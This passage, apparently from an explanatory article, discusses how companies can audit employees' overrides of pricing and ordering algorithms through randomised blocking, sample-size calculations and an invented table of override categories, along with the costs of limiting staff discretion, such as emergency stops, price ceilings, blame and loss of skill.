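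The audit has to be large enough to separate the effect of the overrides from ordinary swings in profit. If σ is the standard deviation of profit, *N* the number of proposals and *p* the share carried out, the standard error of the difference in average profit between the two groups is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

Suppose profit varies with a standard deviation of £40 and the average override is worth £3. To have an 80% chance of detecting that £3 effect at the usual 5% level, the company needs a standard error of about £1.07. That takes around 5,600 proposals if it blocks half and 8,700 if it blocks a fifth. Blocking a fifth takes longer but loses fewer good overrides, which reduces the lost profit from about £8,400 to £5,200. If the company randomises groups of products, it will need more proposals, because products in the same group tend to do well or badly together.

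The company couldn't tell from an average of £3 which overrides to allow, so it should choose a few categories before seeing any results. Here is an invented example with 2,500 proposals in each category, a fifth of them blocked.

| Type of override | Average gain | 95% interval | What to do next |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| New products | +£9 | £5 to £13 | Allow |
| Established, high-value products | +£5 | £1 to £9 | Allow |
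| Established, low-value products: cuts | +£1 | −£3 to £5 | Keep testing |
| Established, low-value products: increases | −£7 | −£11 to −£3 | Block most |

Carrying out all 10,000 overrides would gain £20,000. Blocking the last category would raise that to £37,500. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since the category that looks worst in one sample usually looks that bad partly by chance. The company should check the rule on new proposals and keep carrying out a small random share of the blocked category in case the software or the staff change.

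Zalando kept its experiment secret from its managers. A company would find it hard to keep a permanent audit secret, and staff who discover the audit may resent it. If the company tells staff about the audit, some may stop proposing changes or exaggerate the ones they propose. The company can reduce this problem by blocking only a small share of proposed changes and showing people their own results.

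The audit also misses overrides that nobody proposed. To find those, the company could ask staff for their own estimates on a random sample of products before showing them the recommendations. If their estimates are more accurate than the recommendations they normally accept, they are overriding too little.

### What restrictions cost

A limit that blocks mistaken overrides can also stop staff from correcting a software failure. If a fault prices a £20 toy at a penny, a manager who can change prices by at most 10% can raise it only to 1.1p. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County and the players in the stock game sometimes caught failures, but those studies don't show how many of their corrections a cap or quota would have allowed. A company should probably give staff a separate way to stop the software in an emergency, and review each use afterward so that it doesn't become an unlimited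 override.

People can also set limits for the algorithm in advance. In an example from Chen and colleagues, petrol station software recommends $5.10 a gallon while a nearby rival charges $4.80. The manager sets a ceiling of $5.00, and the station charges the lower of the ceiling and the recommendation. They show mathematically that such a ceiling usually adds nothing if the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the manager's rule doesn't. It can help if the algorithm ignores competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from faulty data. A floor at cost price would have stopped the penny toys, but it would also stop a shop from clearing stock at a loss.

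Researchers have measured people's acceptance of limits on their discretion better than the other costs of those limits. But neither Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments nor the vending-machine study shows whether employees would still be content after a year of having good ideas rejected.

Responsibility is harder to measure. Suppose a planner wants to cut an order from 100 to 50, a cap stops her at 90, and the shop throws away 40 units. Her name is on the order, but the cap caused the waste. Recording both her request and the final order would at least show this. It would also let the company add up what the cap costs, which it can't do if the software rejects any number below 90.

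Staff may also lose skill when software takes over their decisions. A buyer who no longer orders milk stops learning how milk sells, and may be little use when the software fails. The car-parts and Zalando experiments measured profits and prices, but not whether merchants or managers became worse at decisions they no longer made. A company could test this by asking staff for estimates on a small random sample of automated products and tracking their accuracy over several years. This would also give staff some practice, though perhaps not much if they know nobody will use their answers.
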